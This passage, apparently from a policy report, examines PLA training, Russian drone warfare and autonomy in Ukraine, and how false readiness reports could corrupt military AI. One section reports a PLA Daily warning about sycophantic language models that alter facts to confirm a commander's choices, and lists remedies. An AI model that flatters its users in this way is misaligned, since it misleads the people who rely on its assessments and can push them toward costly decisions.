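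Officers can practise against a simulated opponent many more times than against a blue brigade. PLA Daily described in June 2021 how Fang Guoyu, an experienced fighter pilot, lost simulated dogfights to an AI. He had beaten it easily at first, but it learned from his tactics and used them against him. The "virtual commander" that Jia Chenxing's team built offers officers similar practice at the level of a campaign. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition where situations have regular patterns and feedback is quick and clear. A dogfight meets both conditions, but a campaign meets neither very well, so a general who fights many simulated wars could mainly learn how the simulator works.

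How exercises are scored matters most for whether officers learn to use judgement. The Pentagon reports that the PLA wants a realistic simulation system that can evaluate its forces against doctrinal standards, including its joint operations outlines and training regulations. In a hypothetical example, two officers must capture a river crossing, and the system awards up to 40 points for following the prescribed steps, 30 for speed and 30 for limiting losses.

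| | Prescribed steps | Speed | Limiting losses | Total | Total if prescribed steps counted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A bombards the far bank first, as the manual requires | 40 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 50 |
| Officer B skips the bombardment and surprises the defenders | 10 | 30 | 28 | 68 | 63 |

Officer B takes the crossing faster and with fewer losses but scores lower. If promotion depends on the total score, his colleagues will learn to bombard the far bank as prescribed. Giving the prescribed steps half the weight reverses the ranking, so whoever chooses the weights largely decides what kind of officer the system rewards.

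Scoring only by results would remove this bias but create another, because the officer would look for whatever scores well in the simulator, including tactics that work only because of its errors. Any automatic score also fixes in advance how much the crossing is worth and how many casualties are acceptable. An officer who trains only against a score practises finding the best way to serve priorities someone else has set. That skill is useful for a staff officer and is most of what a battalion needs, but he never has to decide whether the crossing is worth taking.

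Automatic scoring need not have this effect. PLA units already hold reviews after exercises (复盘), in which an instructor can ask Officer B why he skipped the bombardment and whether he would do it again. A recording of every order would make that conversation more precise than memory alone would. Much depends on whether the instructor can overrule the score, and on whether officers can say openly that it is wrong.

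Chinese military writers also expect commanders to understand the algorithms they use. This could mean attending a lecture on neural networks or practising how to spot bad recommendations, which is much more useful. An instructor could secretly feed the system false data in one exercise out of five and see who notices, or switch it off halfway through. PLA Daily's November 2026 warning about hidden uncertainty in AI-assisted command is useful to an officer only if he has encountered the problem in training. The warning is about the battlefield, but the danger is similar to that of the "five incapables", except that officers would be relying on software instead of their staff.

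Relying too little on machines is also a problem for the PLA. In 2015 PLA Daily reported that some commanders "do not dare", are unwilling or are unable to use the new types of forces under their command. Training in unmanned systems should make them less afraid. It could also lead officers who used to ignore the machine's advice to always follow it, unless they practise both accepting and rejecting it.

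### Too little, or on other skills?

PLA spending on personnel and training grew substantially in the 2010s, and the force has better-educated recruits, more professional sergeants, new academies and opposing forces that regularly beat its own units in exercises. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that China spends too little on its people in general. However, the PLA puts much less effort into teaching officers to decide independently. Most of the reforms teach people to operate, maintain and connect equipment, or to carry out a joint plan correctly. Exceptions such as free-playing blue forces and the theatre-commander exercises reach officers unevenly.

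Time and the fear of punishment probably limit officers' training in judgement more than money does. Time is a constraint if political study takes anything close to 40% of it. Academies cannot change the consequences officers face when an independent decision goes wrong. The 2019 opinion on honest mistakes addressed those consequences, and if officers believed it, it would probably do more for their judgement than any course in AI. The clearest sign that they have reason to believe it would be published examples of commanders who departed from a plan, failed and were still promoted.

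## What Russia's war in Ukraine shows about people and machines

The PLA has to judge its officers by exercises, but the Russian army has been fighting a large war since February 2022. Ukraine is a useful comparison because its army also grew out of the Soviet one, but its government is a democracy. A habit found only in the Russian army is therefore less likely to come from the Soviet inheritance alone. The comparison is rough because Ukraine is much smaller, is defending its own territory and receives Western weapons and intelligence.

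### From one command system to many small tools

Russian doctrine called for an automated network, and the Unified Tactical-Level Control System was to be its front-line part. Secure radios and onboard computers were meant to give units a shared live picture of the battle. The army reportedly used the system in a large exercise in 2016 and had moved it into production by 2018. CSIS cites field reports that the data links were unreliable, integration varied from unit to unit, and the system was vulnerable to jamming.

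CSIS blames the weaknesses of Russian command systems on the institutes that design them. These institutes date from Soviet times and are good at missiles and jamming equipment, but they lack the staff and methods for modern software. Luzin, writing before the full-scale invasion, thought that poorly trained officers and the army's way of making decisions limited what its new communications could achieve. Better radios would have solved only part of this problem, because a company commander who has to wait for orders can do little with a shared picture of the battlefield.

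Soldiers filled the gap with civilian software. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In 2024 the Russian authorities banned Discord for hosting content they considered extremist or illegal, which disrupted drone crews in battle. Many crews kept using it through workarounds because they had nothing as good. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest spread through unofficial channels and secretly sent out soldiers' locations and files.

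Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote Russian replacements, and the army adopted those that worked. The most important is Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), which turns drone observations into firing instructions for a gun. Its developers are unknown. It appeared in 2023, reached some units for trials in early 2024 and had become fairly common by August 2025.

The ministry still wants a larger system. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, which is supposed to give all combat units a shared picture of the battle, and in September the ministry convened a council to plan a single system for managing drones. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworked version of the failed system. In the 2010s the designers started with the whole network, but since 2023 the ministry has tried to connect small tools only after they have worked in combat.

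### From a drone's camera to a gun

CSIS describes how a drone crew, a fire-control officer and a gun crew work together with Glaz/Groza.

| Step | What a person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | The operator flies the drone and watches the video | Displays the drone's position |
| Mark it | The operator puts a crosshair on the target and clicks | Works out the coordinates and sends them to a second crew member |
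| Prepare to fire | A fire-control officer reviews the result | Calculates the gun's settings |
| Fire | The officer sends the mission to a gun crew, which fires | Passes on the settings |
| Correct | The operator marks where the shell landed | Calculates new settings |

People still make the decisions here, and the software does the calculations. This fits the ministry's position, which Bendett describes as keeping a human in the loop. But no step requires anyone to check the operator's choice of target. If he mistakes a farm lorry for an ammunition lorry, the officer may see only a point on a map, and the software will aim at the farm lorry just as accurately.

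CSIS writes that this method cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. It does not report timed trials, and "hours" may describe the old method of map reading and voice reports at its slowest. The software speeds up only the calculation and the messages. If a battery used to need 20 minutes for these and 40 minutes to get a superior's permission, cutting the 20 minutes to 2 would reduce the total only from 60 minutes to 42. If Russian units do fire within minutes, fairly junior officers must be approving these strikes themselves, which is more delegation than the Soviet tradition would suggest.

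The other widely quoted figure, that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions, comes from Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, the deputy commander of Russia's drone branch. He has an interest in a high number because his branch competes for recruits and money. The figure also counts missions, so one small drone that misses a trench may count as much as a barrage of fifty shells. Ukrainian accounts have their own bias but agree on the general picture. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) attributes the vast majority of front-line casualties to drones.

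### How far autonomy has gone

Bondar (2026) examined several Russian weapons for the same research centre in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Three of them have reached the front with some claim to autonomy.

| Weapon | What the operator does | What the weapon reportedly does by itself | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Selects the target | Steers the final approach | A Russian operator's account, though Ukrainian specialists doubt it for one filmed attack |
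| Molniya | Locks on to the target | Follows the target and finishes the attack if the radio link fails | Russian reports that it is standard on all mass-produced versions |
| V2U | Launches it | Navigates, searches for a target and selects it | Wreckage and observed flights |

The Molniya matters most for now because it is cheap and plentiful. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. Its software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. It follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, so the operator chooses the target by locking on to that shape.

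Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the Russian V2U drones they recovered in June and July 2025, but no modem or other radio link in those from October and November. The drones carried an Nvidia computer and image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

The lack of a modem in later V2U drones is strong evidence that nobody could redirect or recall them after launch. That seems to fall short of Russia's own position at the United Nations on human intervention. It is weaker evidence about how the drones chose targets, because a drone without a radio could fly to a location entered before launch. Bondar's most striking case is a group of seven V2Us that reportedly left their planned route in May 2025, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. But V2Us still had modems a month or two later,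 so an operator could have redirected the group.

Other assessments are more cautious. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) states that no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield find, select and attack targets independently. This contradicts Bondar, though The Decoder drew on research into an operation in December 2024, before the V2U lost its modem. Throughout 2026 Russia tried to recruit tens of thousands more people for its drone units, which it would hardly need if most of its drones could find their own targets. By late 2026 a person probably still chose the target in the great majority of Russian drone attacks, and software sometimes completed the attack.

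The war offers little support for the substitution claim. Russian engineers automated the final seconds of drone flights because Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link. This partly replaced drone pilots, who posed no threat to Putin. There is no comparable evidence that software has taken decisions away from Russian generals.

### Drone schools and the operator database

In 2022 the Russian army had no structured drone training, and many commanders whose experience came from earlier wars were slow to see the need for it. Volunteers opened their own schools. One of these, Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded that year, now has centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. According to Bondar, it has trained thousands of people, typically in courses of two to three months, and volunteer schools update their lessons faster than the state does.

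The government continued to let private groups train thousands of drone pilots even after June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary company mutinied and marched towards Moscow. This suggests that preventing coups was not its only concern. But the defence ministry later brought some of the best pilots under its own command. In August 2024 it created the Rubicon centre, partly by absorbing elite volunteer units. Rubicon's operators travel to a sector of the front to fight and set up a local drone school.

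Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics where Rubicon appeared. Its crews attacked supply lines, antennas, satellite terminals and the heavy drones that Ukraine uses as bombers. Choosing to hit an antenna rather than a soldier in a trench requires judgement about what matters in the battle, and that judgement probably explains part of Rubicon's success. Rubicon's record also provides the war's closest comparison of skilled and ordinary crews in one army, although Rubicon may have had better equipment too.

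In November 2025 Russia formally established the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch with Rubicon as its leading formation. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists eight brigades whose place in the chain of command is known. Six serve with the regional groupings of forces, and two belong to the reserve of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief, Vladimir Putin.

IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) describes ministry documents that colleges and local authorities put online, apparently by mistake. The documents set a target of adding 78,800 people in 2026, including 10,000 transferred from other units. A former deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence put the force at 87,000 before this expansion, according to Militarnyi's *Focus on Drones and Ground Forces* (2026). The two figures add up to 165,800,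 close to the 165,500 that Ukraine's commander-in-chief expected by the end of the year, according to United24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year-End* (2026). The match makes the plan more believable, although Ukrainian intelligence may have relied on the same documents. It does not show that Russia met the target.

The schools probably had too little capacity for the plan. In December 2025 the ministry estimated that the 61 institutions listed for the first stage of training could take about 1,600 trainees at a time. It wanted 58,000 recruits from among students, graduates of drone courses, former aviation personnel and women with relevant training. If the institutions had trained all of them in one year, each recruit would have had about ten days of training. With two-month courses like Archangel's, the same institutions could train only about 9,600 people a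 year. The ministry may have added schools, and some recruits could already fly, but it had to expand training greatly or accept much shorter courses.

The quality of recruits may also have suffered. The Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) noted that the campaign put more emphasis than usual on good candidates. But a Telegram author quoted in United24 Media's *Underperforming Students Become the Backbone of Russia's Drone Recruitment Drive* claimed that the first roughly 2,000 student recruits were failing students who faced expulsion and the draft if they refused. United24 is a Ukrainian outlet and has an interest in promoting this claim.

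The ministry has also begun to track the performance of individual drone operators. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflicted on Ukraine. That August, staff at one headquarters showed him software that collects operators' reports and video and ties each pilot's footage to a personal number. Instructors can use it to see whether a pilot is improving, and developers can use the footage to train AI. The ministry released the video of this visit, and CSIS thinks it was most likely partly propaganda.

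The personal number identifies the pilot but does not prove that the vehicle he hit was a working tank, so CSIS goes too far in believing that it makes results impossible to falsify. The database could help a large force find its best pilots and make them instructors. It also lets superiors watch operators closely, which suits a ruler who keeps his soldiers and uses software to supervise them. But if the ministry rewards pilots for the number of hits, they will have a reason to attack easy targets instead of the antennas.

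### Infantry assaults and three weeks of training

Russia's infantry has fared very differently. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) estimates at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September, and around 700,000 including the missing. The independent Russian outlet published the estimate in November 2026, using death records that hackers had taken from Rosstat, the state statistics agency. The 700,000 figure has a large margin of error, mostly for the last 12 months, according to Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026). According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026), Rosstat denies that the hackers obtained its data. But journalists had separately confirmed 285,881 deaths from sources such as social media posts and photographs of graves.

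Officers made up as much as 10% of confirmed Russian deaths early in the war but only 2–3% by November 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Almost 283,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026) attributes this to new tactics and to the growing use of recruited infantry, who face a much higher risk than their commanders. The change preserves officers' experience, but it also means that the people who decide whether an assault is worth its losses rarely take part in it.

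Bondar reports that contract soldiers may receive only three weeks of training before joining front-line operations. An example with invented figures shows why an army might choose this. Suppose a soldier with 3 weeks of training lasts an average of 4 weeks at the front before he is killed or wounded, and one with 12 weeks of training lasts 10. Twelve weeks of training could then prepare either four soldiers who serve a total of 16 weeks at the front or one who serves 10.

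| | 3 weeks of training | 12 weeks of training |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at the front | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Killed or wounded each week | 250 | 100 |
| Soldiers in training at any time | 750 | 1,200 |

The longer course prevents 150 casualties a week but keeps another 450 men away from the front. A general who needs soldiers now and does not value their lives highly will prefer the short course.

Russia has so far replaced these losses by paying people to enlist. St Petersburg, for example, cut its payment to recruits in 2026 but still offers 3.5 million roubles (about €38,000). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026) reports that about 200,000 people signed contracts in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. At that rate, the 68,800 new drone recruits in the ministry's plan would account for about one in six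 of the year's contracts.

Russia has concentrated skill in a few trades, above all among drone pilots, their instructors and their support engineers, while giving many infantrymen very little training. The charge that it neglects human skill is therefore too broad. The policy is harsh, but it is coherent if drones do most of the killing. Ukraine has also struggled to train infantry in wartime, and its basic course lasted only about a month until late 2024.

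The Russian army can still send its skilled drone specialists into infantry assaults. In September 2024 two well-known specialists, Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergei Gritsai, died in an assault after their commander had broken up their drone unit. Lysakovsky had recorded a video beforehand saying that this was about to happen. Defence Minister Belousov ordered an inquiry after pro-war bloggers protested. Recruits to the new drone branch appear to face the same risk. IStories found that additions to student recruits' contracts allow the army to move them to the infantry at any time, though officials deny this, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). A commander short of infantry can therefore send a pilot who took months to train into an assault and lose him within a day.

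### Initiative from below in Ukraine and Russia

Volunteers were just as important in Ukraine, and the army there adopted their work sooner. In early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that Russia was about one and a half to two years behind because Ukraine already had Delta, a shared digital map with tools for controlling drones. Russia also created its separate drone branch after Ukraine did.

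CSIS finds that the Russian army is often slow to invent things but quick to spread what works. Russian officials have done better at recognising good weapons than at ordering them in advance. The Molniya drone began in garage workshops and first appeared in combat reports in May 2024, and the state then financed mass production. Kronshtadt, a drone company that depends heavily on government contracts, promoted drone swarms from 2021 onwards, but Bondar found no evidence that any reached the front. By August 2025, industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

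Central power helps with this kind of expansion because once the minister backs a tool, he can put it into academies, factories and front-line training at the same time. But Ukraine has also expanded quickly. Its defence ministry claims more than 257,000 verified drone strikes in October 2026, nearly two and a half times as many as in January. CSIS's judgement on Russian speed predates this growth and may no longer hold.

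The two countries also treat initiative differently after it succeeds. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and spend them on equipment they choose, so a crew that needs a different drone can get one without persuading senior commanders. Russia's defence ministry tends to take control of successful projects. *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026) describes a centralised command that oversees drone development, purchase, use and training. This should make supplies more regular, but it may leave less room for inventions from small workshops.

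Ukraine's choices also reflect the value it places on its soldiers' lives. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) lists protecting those lives as an aim of Ukraine's drone strategy, and The Decoder reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. People usually steer these robots by remote control. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that human oversight remains critical to decisions to attack. Both armies therefore leave most targeting to people, and they differ more in the tasks for which they will risk soldiers' lives.

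### A Chinese war at sea and in the air

Much of this experience may not apply to a war over Taiwan. Ukraine's drone branch hit its targets at an average distance of 3.55 kilometres in autumn 2026, according to its commander. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so the cheap drones that dominate the Ukrainian front would matter mainly after a landing. Before that, ships, aircraft and long-range missiles, which volunteers cannot build in garages, would do most of the fighting.

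China could not copy Russia's division between skilled operators and expendable infantry at sea. A destroyer needs a trained crew in nearly every position, and a navy cannot replace a lost crew with recruits who have had three weeks of training. Neglecting training would therefore hurt the PLA more at sea than it has hurt Russia on land.

Russia can train recognition software on video from hundreds of strikes a day, while China has no recent naval battles to learn from. The pressure towards autonomy might be stronger in a war over Taiwan than in Ukraine, because drones and missiles would fly much further from their operators and the United States would try to jam the links. Ukraine's use of naval drones against Russian ships offers some evidence about fighting at sea, but Ukraine is a defender with almost no fleet, so its position is closer to Taiwan's than to China's.

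Russia also had time to learn. It founded Rubicon two and a half years after the invasion, and Glaz/Groza took about two years to become common. A Chinese landing could succeed or fail within weeks, in which case the PLA would have to fight with the officers, habits and software it had on the first day.

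## Whether fear and purges spoil the data that military AI needs

Software that plans a landing needs data on how many of the PLA's vehicles work, how many crews are complete and how well they shoot. Much of this data comes from officers' reports, and officers who fear for their careers have a reason to inflate the figures. Some analysts conclude that authoritarian control undermines military AI, because the fear that keeps officers obedient also corrupts the data the software needs.

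### How a false report becomes a recommendation

In an invented example, a general has to decide whether to attack with brigades that are really 60% ready. Each of three levels of command adds 10 percentage points before passing the figure on, and a planning aid recommends an attack if readiness is above 75%.

| Level | Figure it starts from | Figure it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 60% | 70% |
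| Group army | 70% | 80% |
| Theatre command | 80% | 90% |
| Planning aid | 90% | Recommends an attack |

Each level overstated readiness by only ten points, which can pass for optimism, for example if a staff counts a tank as ready because the missing part should arrive next week. Even if one level had been honest, the decision aid would still have received a figure of 80% and recommended an attack.

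More reports would not help, because the error always runs one way. Suppose honest reports were typically 10 points too high or too low. Averaged over 100 brigades, these errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of one point (10 divided by the square root of 100). If every report is also 30 points too high, the average will be about 90% instead of 60%, give or take one point. Adding reports only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure. Honest inspections of just five brigades would give about 60%, with a typical error of 4.5 points, which is accurate enough to stop the attack.

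If reported readiness rises from 80% to 90%, a general can't tell whether the brigades have improved or their officers are more frightened. He could subtract 30 points himself if he knew that officers always exaggerated by that amount. A standard discount would also penalize honest commanders, because the decision aid would treat a brigade that truthfully reported 60% as 30% ready. Its commander would then have to start exaggerating too.

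False reports can also distort what a system learns. If a model is trained on past battles in which units reported 90% readiness but fought as if they were 60% ready, it will learn to discount the reported figure. Accurate battle results can therefore correct for false readiness reports, but not if officers have invented the results too. The PLA has no recent battles to provide real results.

A March 2025 commentary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute described Chinese intelligence officers as reluctant to contradict what leaders expect, and warned that AI models trained on filtered intelligence could exaggerate China's chances against Taiwan. It compared this danger to Russia's miscalculation before the invasion of Ukraine.

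Lim connects the argument to Xi's purges. These continued when the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the Party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Rob Pierce and Christopher Nye had already argued that the purges would distort what officers tell Xi. Lim adds that the same reports feed the software that is supposed to make up for weak officers, so the distortion affects it too. He also cites an estimate that nearly half of the PLA's key leadership posts are filled only on an interim basis. An acting commander who hopes for a permanent appointment has another reason to report good news.

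Lim expects AI to make the problem worse by making false figures look certain. This is plausible because a general may know that the colonel who wrote a report exaggerates, while a percentage on a screen has no obvious author. But Lim has no evidence that Chinese commanders trust a false figure more when it comes from software, and if they would have believed the colonel anyway, the software does no additional harm.

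### What PLA Daily writes about bad data

PLA Daily's contributors know that AI needs good data. Using keyword searches, Lim found about 340 articles that linked AI to training data, data quality or related subjects. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some contributors warned that a model trained on skewed data might waste fire on secondary targets. Others described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a system does well on a narrow test and badly elsewhere.

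They also write about falsification. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026, an eightfold increase in the yearly rate. These numbers are small, and one campaign against false reporting could explain most of the rise. Terms for false or concealed reporting were more common, appearing in 50 to 70 articles a year.

Lim tried several combinations of search terms but found no article that connected political pressure on officers to false data in military AI, although well over a hundred discussed both AI and data integrity. The articles that came up concerned civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation of data, or technical flaws in datasets.

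Lim offers two explanations for this silence. Chinese officers may see the connection but be unable to print it, because they would be blaming Xi's own campaign for the lies, or they may not have seen it. Lim says that open sources cannot show which is correct and that his argument does not depend on the second. Even if officers do see the problem, he argues, an army that cannot name it in its own press cannot debate it there or train against it.

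Lim's first reading is more convincing, since PLA Daily has complained for years about units that put on a show for their superiors. But the newspaper's silence would be stronger evidence if Lim had compared it with a military newspaper in a democracy, which might also seldom connect pressure from above to the training of AI. A keyword search could also miss a cautious hint. The PLA can also improve its data without naming a culprit, since an inspector can count the tanks that start without explaining why the brigade's figure was wrong.

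### Punishing false reports

In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, China's Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", Lim reports. It also warned against incomplete implementation of the Chairman Responsibility System, under which Xi has the final say over the armed forces. The regulations are good evidence that the leadership considers falsification a real problem, but they do not show how common it is.

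Whether such rules make officers more honest depends on what happens to those who admit a problem. Suppose a commander whose brigade is 60% ready would lose 3 points of standing by admitting it, and 20 points if his superiors caught him reporting 90%. Telling the truth is better for his standing only if the chance of being caught is above 3/20, or 15%. Doubling the penalty for lying to 40 points would lower the threshold to 7.5%, so more commanders would tell the truth.

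A purge may also increase the punishment for admitting weakness. If a commander now loses 12 points for honestly reporting 60%, because superiors take it as a sign of disloyalty or incompetence, the chance of detection needed to deter lying rises to 12/40, or 30%. More commanders will lie, even though the penalty for lying has doubled to 40 points. Fear therefore spoils the data only if officers fear reporting bad news more than being caught lying. Xi's campaign could in principle improve the data if it removed officers who falsified reports and protected those who admitted faults.

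### AI that flatters commanders

Software can mislead a commander even if his officers are honest. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports on a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 about AI models that alter the facts to suit their users. This happens partly because developers train language models to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree with them.

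The article said a flattering model could confirm a choice a commander has already made and ignore the alternatives. It called this a "severe threat" because the PLA is bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. In the readiness example, a commander who wants to attack might get a favourable assessment even from a system given the true figure of 60%.

AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian summary, lists the remedies that PLA Daily proposed.

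| Remedy | Does it help against flattery? | Does it help against inflated readiness reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Train models not to flatter, and test whether they keep to the facts under pressure | Yes | No, because the model would faithfully repeat 90% |
| Make the system state its assumptions and the evidence against its advice | Yes | Only if someone questions the 90%, or the system has other evidence |
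| Check the answer with several models | Yes, if they do not all flatter in the same way | No, if they all receive the same reports |
| Play through the plan against an opponent | Yes | Only if the simulated brigades have their true strength |
| Keep people supervising the system | Yes, if they can disagree with the commander | Yes, if they have seen the brigades |

The proposals are sensible for the problem PLA Daily described. An instructor could easily test a system by submitting the same plan twice, once as the general's favourite and once as a captured enemy plan, and comparing the assessments. But most of the proposals assume that the information going into the model is sound, and a human staff that flatters its general could also undo the last one.

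Flattery by AI is also a problem in democratic armies. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is rushing to deploy language-model tools, although research suggests that they can undermine human thought and communication.

### Spirals of delusion

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue more broadly in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may weaken authoritarian governments. They were replying to the historian Yuval Harari and others who claim that AI favours tyranny because it centralises data and power. They liken governments to systems that correct themselves through feedback. Democracies receive feedback from voters, opposition parties and the press, while autocracies suppress much of it and rely on statistics, which officials learn to manipulate.

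The main examples are Chinese and civilian. Officials whose promotion depended on economic growth falsified the figures or neglected other problems to pursue growth. In Wuhan, local authorities concealed the early spread of COVID-19 from Beijing. During Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from villages into city flats to improve the statistics, and many of those people became poor again. Xi later doubted whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach.

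Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning can compound such errors, because its predictions influence the data it receives next. If software uses arrest records to look for dissidents, the police will watch the groups they already suspect and arrest more of them, which will appear to confirm the prediction. The same could happen in an army. If software sends inspectors to the brigades that report the lowest readiness, they will find faults in honest brigades and never visit those that exaggerate, so the records will seem to show that brigades reporting high readiness have no problems.

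The argument that fear and purges spoil data is strong where the government cannot independently check the result, but weaker where cameras supply the data directly. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped suppress later protests. These governments wanted to identify people in the street, which did not require anyone to report honestly on their own performance.

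Autocrats can also preserve some feedback. Farrell and his colleagues mention speculation in a 2013 study that China had been slow to delete online complaints because its leaders found them useful. PLA Daily's criticism of incapable commanders may serve a similar purpose, although the leadership can learn more from it about types of failing than about any particular brigade.

The problem predates AI. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who represses his opponents to reduce an immediate threat. Because of the repression, he would suffer more if he lost power, so he cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence. He then makes more mistakes and ends up in an information bubble, even though he calculates rationally at every step. Their model explains why a ruler might tolerate bad information, but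 it does not include a machine that could inform him independently of his subordinates.

### Sensors and recordings

Military AI has such independent sources in some fields. Lim limits his argument to systems that rely on human reporting, such as those using readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. He considers systems for targeting, computer vision and undersea tracking much less exposed, because they learn mainly from sensors. Officers do not make the radar track of an incoming missile look better as they pass it up the chain of command.

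Many planning systems combine both kinds of data. The software that planned the capture of the harbour, for example, would take the enemy's positions mostly from images and the condition of the attacking battalion mostly from reports. It could be right about the enemy and still wrongly predict victory because it overestimated the attackers. The leaders who distrust their senior officers most would be relying on AI for the judgements that depend most on those officers' reports.

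Sensor data can still depend on human judgement. Someone may have to decide whether a blurred image shows a destroyed tank or a damaged one, and a unit that wants credit for destroying a tank will prefer to call it destroyed. A model trained on such labels will overestimate how effective the weapon is. Its users can correct these labels more easily than a false readiness report, because the image survives and someone else can check it.

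Automatic recording could make officers' reports more honest for the same reason. Russia's database of drone operators lets superiors compare a claimed hit with the video. Readiness is harder to film, but engine logs show which vehicles have moved, and simulators record how often crews hit their targets. If the planning aid in the first example gave equal weight to these records, which show 60%, and the reports, which show 90%, its estimate would be 75%, slightly too low for it to recommend an attack.

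It would be more useful to investigate the 30-point gap. Regularly comparing reports with records would raise a lying commander's chance of being caught, perhaps above the 30% at which commanders do better by reporting honestly even during a purge. Officers would try to game the records, for example by driving tanks round the yard to build up engine hours. An army can catch some of these tricks by recording several things at once, since a tank that has only circled the yard has used no ammunition. The political requirement is harder to meet, because somebody has to be willing to tell the leadership that the reports and the records disagree.

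### Inflated reports in democracies

False reporting is common in democratic armies too, as the inflated American counts of enemy dead in Vietnam showed. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

Readiness reporting in the US Army is a better-documented case. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described how officers routinely certified training and inspections that had not taken place. They cited a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days, yet reports often claimed that units had met the requirements. This happened without a purge, mainly because the demands on officers were too great. But the errors also ran in one direction, so a planning system that used the reports would have overestimated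 the units' readiness.

Autocracies may still exaggerate more. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite readings of their night-time light. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. Economic statistics are not readiness reports, and nobody outside the PLA can check its brigades in this way. But the gap between official figures and satellite readings was larger where officials had no free press or opposition to contradict them.

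In democracies, more people can expose a false report without losing their freedom. The US Army's college published Wong and Gerras's findings, and in 2018 the army secretary, Mark Esper, dropped some of the compulsory training and paperwork. Exposure can take much longer in wartime. In December 2019 the Washington Post published government interviews about Afghanistan, in which a retired colonel who had advised American commanders said that staff altered every data point to give the best possible picture. The newspaper had fought in court for three years to obtain the interviews, and the war had lasted 18 years by the time they were published.
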